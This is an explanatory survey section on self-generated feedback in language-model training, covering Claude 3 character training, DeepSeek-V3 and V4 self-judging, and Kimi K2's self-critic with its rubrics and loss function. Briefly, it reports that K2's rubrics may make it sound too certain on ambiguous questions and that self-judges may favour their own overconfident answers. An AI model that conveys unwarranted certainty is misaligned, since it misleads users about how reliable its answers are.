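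Anthropic first used a variant called character training on Claude 3. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes the steps:

1. Researchers write a list of traits, such as telling the truth instead of what people want to hear.
2. Claude writes messages that a person might send and that are relevant to a trait.
3. Claude reads the traits and writes several answers to each message.
4. Claude ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits.
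5. The researchers train a preference model on these rankings and use it to train Claude.

Amanda Askell, who worked on the traits at Anthropic, calls the method a form of Constitutional AI "without any human data" in an interview quoted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Claude produces the prompts, answers and rankings, but people still write the traits and provide outside correction by closely checking how each trait changes Claude's behaviour and adjusting it. Anthropic gives no figures from these checks, so outsiders cannot tell how far Claude's rankings agreed with the researchers' own judgment or whether other abilities suffered.

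Many users found Claude 3 more engaging, and Anthropic thinks character training may be part of the reason. The company also warns that an engaging model does not necessarily have a good character, and that wanting too much to be engaging would be a flaw. User preferences alone would therefore be a poor test of character training.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used the model's own votes as feedback on general tasks where no program could check the answer, and added written principles to guide what the votes rewarded. DeepSeek reports a significant improvement in subjective evaluations but gives no figures alongside that claim.

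The votes here are judgments of quality, whereas *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* counted matching answers to mathematics problems. As in mathematics, voting increases errors wherever the judge is usually wrong, for instance because it is biased against short answers. Correcting such a bias requires information from outside the model.

### How Kimi K2 trains its critic

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, gets some of this outside information from tasks with checkable answers. Moonshot's Kimi website describes the model as acting as "its own critic" on tasks such as research reports, where no program can decide whether the answer is good. The training works as follows:

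1. Moonshot trains the model to judge answers, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. This gives the critic its starting ability.
2. The model writes several answers to each general prompt.
3. The critic compares the answers in pairs, using written grading criteria, or rubrics. Some describe general qualities such as clarity and natural conversation. Others ban specific tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question, and Moonshot's staff write further criteria for particular kinds of instruction.
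4. Reinforcement learning makes the better-ranked answers more probable.
5. Meanwhile, the model also attempts tasks with checkable answers, and Moonshot uses the results to keep updating the critic.

The last step presumably teaches the critic to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Moonshot hopes this will also improve its judgment of open-ended work. That is plausible for qualities like accuracy and sound reasoning, but a math problem gives no evidence of whether people prefer a warm tone or a short answer. *Self-Taught Evaluators* showed with its judge that gains on one kind of judgment need not carry over to another.

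Some of the critic's biases come from its rubrics, which reward direct, decisive answers and penalise phrases such as "this may not be accurate". Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may therefore sound too certain when a question is ambiguous. The rubrics push towards certainty on every prompt where caution would be appropriate.

The training objective does little to stop such a push from building up. For each prompt, Moonshot samples K answers and minimises

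L = (1/K) Σ [ r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ log( π_θ(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x) ) ]²

averaged over all prompts. Here r(x, yᵢ) is the reward for answer yᵢ, r̄(x) is the average reward of the K answers, π_old is the model that wrote them, and τ controls how far the new model moves. The loss is zero when each answer's implicit reward, measured against π_old and with τ in place of β, equals its lead over the average. For example, if τ is 0.3 and an answer's reward is 0.3 above average, the target is to make that answer e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable.

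Because π_old is the previous model rather than the starting one, the restraint applies to each update but not to the total change. Three updates that each reached this target would make the answer about 20 times as probable.

Moonshot uses other safeguards against problems seen in small-seed loops. It sets a token limit for each type of task, cuts off longer answers and penalises them. The penalty trains the model to finish within the limit, which the cap in Kim and colleagues' Mistral experiment did not do. To prevent forgetting, Moonshot also trains K2 to imitate hand-picked examples during reinforcement learning, much as ChatGLM's developers proposed. It starts creative and reasoning tasks at a high sampling temperature to encourage variety, then lowers it. Moonshot reports benefits from these measures but doesn't give figures for drift or forgetting with and without them.

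In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, based on more than 3,000 votes from users who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. Users liked its answers, but the ranking does not measure how accurate the critic was or how much it contributed to that result. Moonshot has since published reports on two successors, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and *Kimi K3* (2026), so its current practice may differ from what it reported for K2.

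### DeepSeek-V4 combines the writer and the judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more recent use of self-made labels, in models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. For tasks that are easy to check, DeepSeek computes rewards with programs and test cases. For other tasks, a generative reward model reasons about each output and evaluates it using rubrics. This replaces the conventional reward models that DeepSeek previously trained, which output only a score and require many human labels.

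DeepSeek's model both writes the answers and judges them, and reinforcement learning trains the two abilities together. DeepSeek states that the model's reasoning ability makes its scoring robust, and that it needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Of these production methods, this is the closest to learning from a small human seed set. But DeepSeek does not say how many annotations it used, how accurate the judge was, or what counted as a correct judgment during training, though the standard was probably the human annotations and rubrics.

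When one network both writes and judges, the judge improves as the model gets better at reasoning, and it keeps up with the model's current writing. But a change in the model's writing can also change how it judges. Wei and colleagues analysed this situation, in which preferences shift towards a model's outputs. Training the judge directly should help if the human annotations cover the kinds of answers that appear later. A small set may miss new habits, and the report's account of the judge does not mention a test for them.

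DeepSeek uses this training to produce specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then merges more than ten of them into one final model by on-policy distillation. The final model (the student) writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. The loss is

L = Σ wᵢ KL( π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ )

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. KL divergence measured in this direction penalises the student for writing things that the specialist finds improbable. DeepSeek says that this avoids much of the performance loss that often occurs when developers average several models' parameters or train on all the tasks together.

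Distillation might reduce forgetting, because each skill still has a specialist to represent it while the student learns. It also trains the student on its own samples, which *RL's Razor* linked to less forgetting. But matching a specialist does not correct its preferences. If a specialist that judges its own answers has learned to favour overconfident ones, the student will learn to favour them too.

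The report's standard benchmarks are almost all tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, programming and factual questions. They are useful for detecting lost skills, but they barely measure performance on the open-ended tasks for which DeepSeek needs the self-judging reward.

### What these reports leave unmeasured

The table compares the labellers. Llama 2 is the only one whose labels came from a separate reward model.

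| Model | What starts the labeller | Outside correction | Evidence about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Public and in-house preference data | New human comparisons during training | Developers noticed lost skills, but gave no figures |
| Claude 3, character training | Claude and a written list of traits | Researchers check each trait's effect | Informal user reports |
| DeepSeek-V3 | The model's own judgment and written principles | The written principles | Better subjective evaluations, without figures |
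| Kimi K2 | Public and in-house preference data | Results on checkable tasks, and human-written rubrics | Human votes on the finished model |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rubrics and a small set of human annotations | Probably the same annotations and rubrics | Mostly checkable benchmarks |

Developers evidently consider self-made labels useful enough for large commercial models, and they combine them with other signals. Their reports do not show how much the self-made labels contribute, because none includes a matching run without them. Human votes for K2, for example, reflect its pre-training, imitation data and checkable tasks as well as its critic. Moonshot did publish such a comparison for K2's method of stabilising training, using two small models, one with the method and one without. A similar test of the critic could keep the prompts and preference data the same and replace the critic with a separate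 reward model.

Developers also choose what to disclose, so the absence of reported drift is weak evidence that none occurred. Meta mentioned the lost rhymes even though it had no figures, but another company could fix such a problem without reporting it.

Smaller controlled experiments had mixed results. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model did almost as well on four benchmarks when it judged its own open-ended answers as when much larger models judged them. In *RLVP* (2026), a critic based on the model being trained caught every rule violation in one test where all attempts at the task failed, but it also raised false alarms about 6% of the time. Training on its verdicts had no effect, while a fixed rule worked in every run. Freezing the critic did not help, so the problem was its false alarms rather than changes in its judgment.
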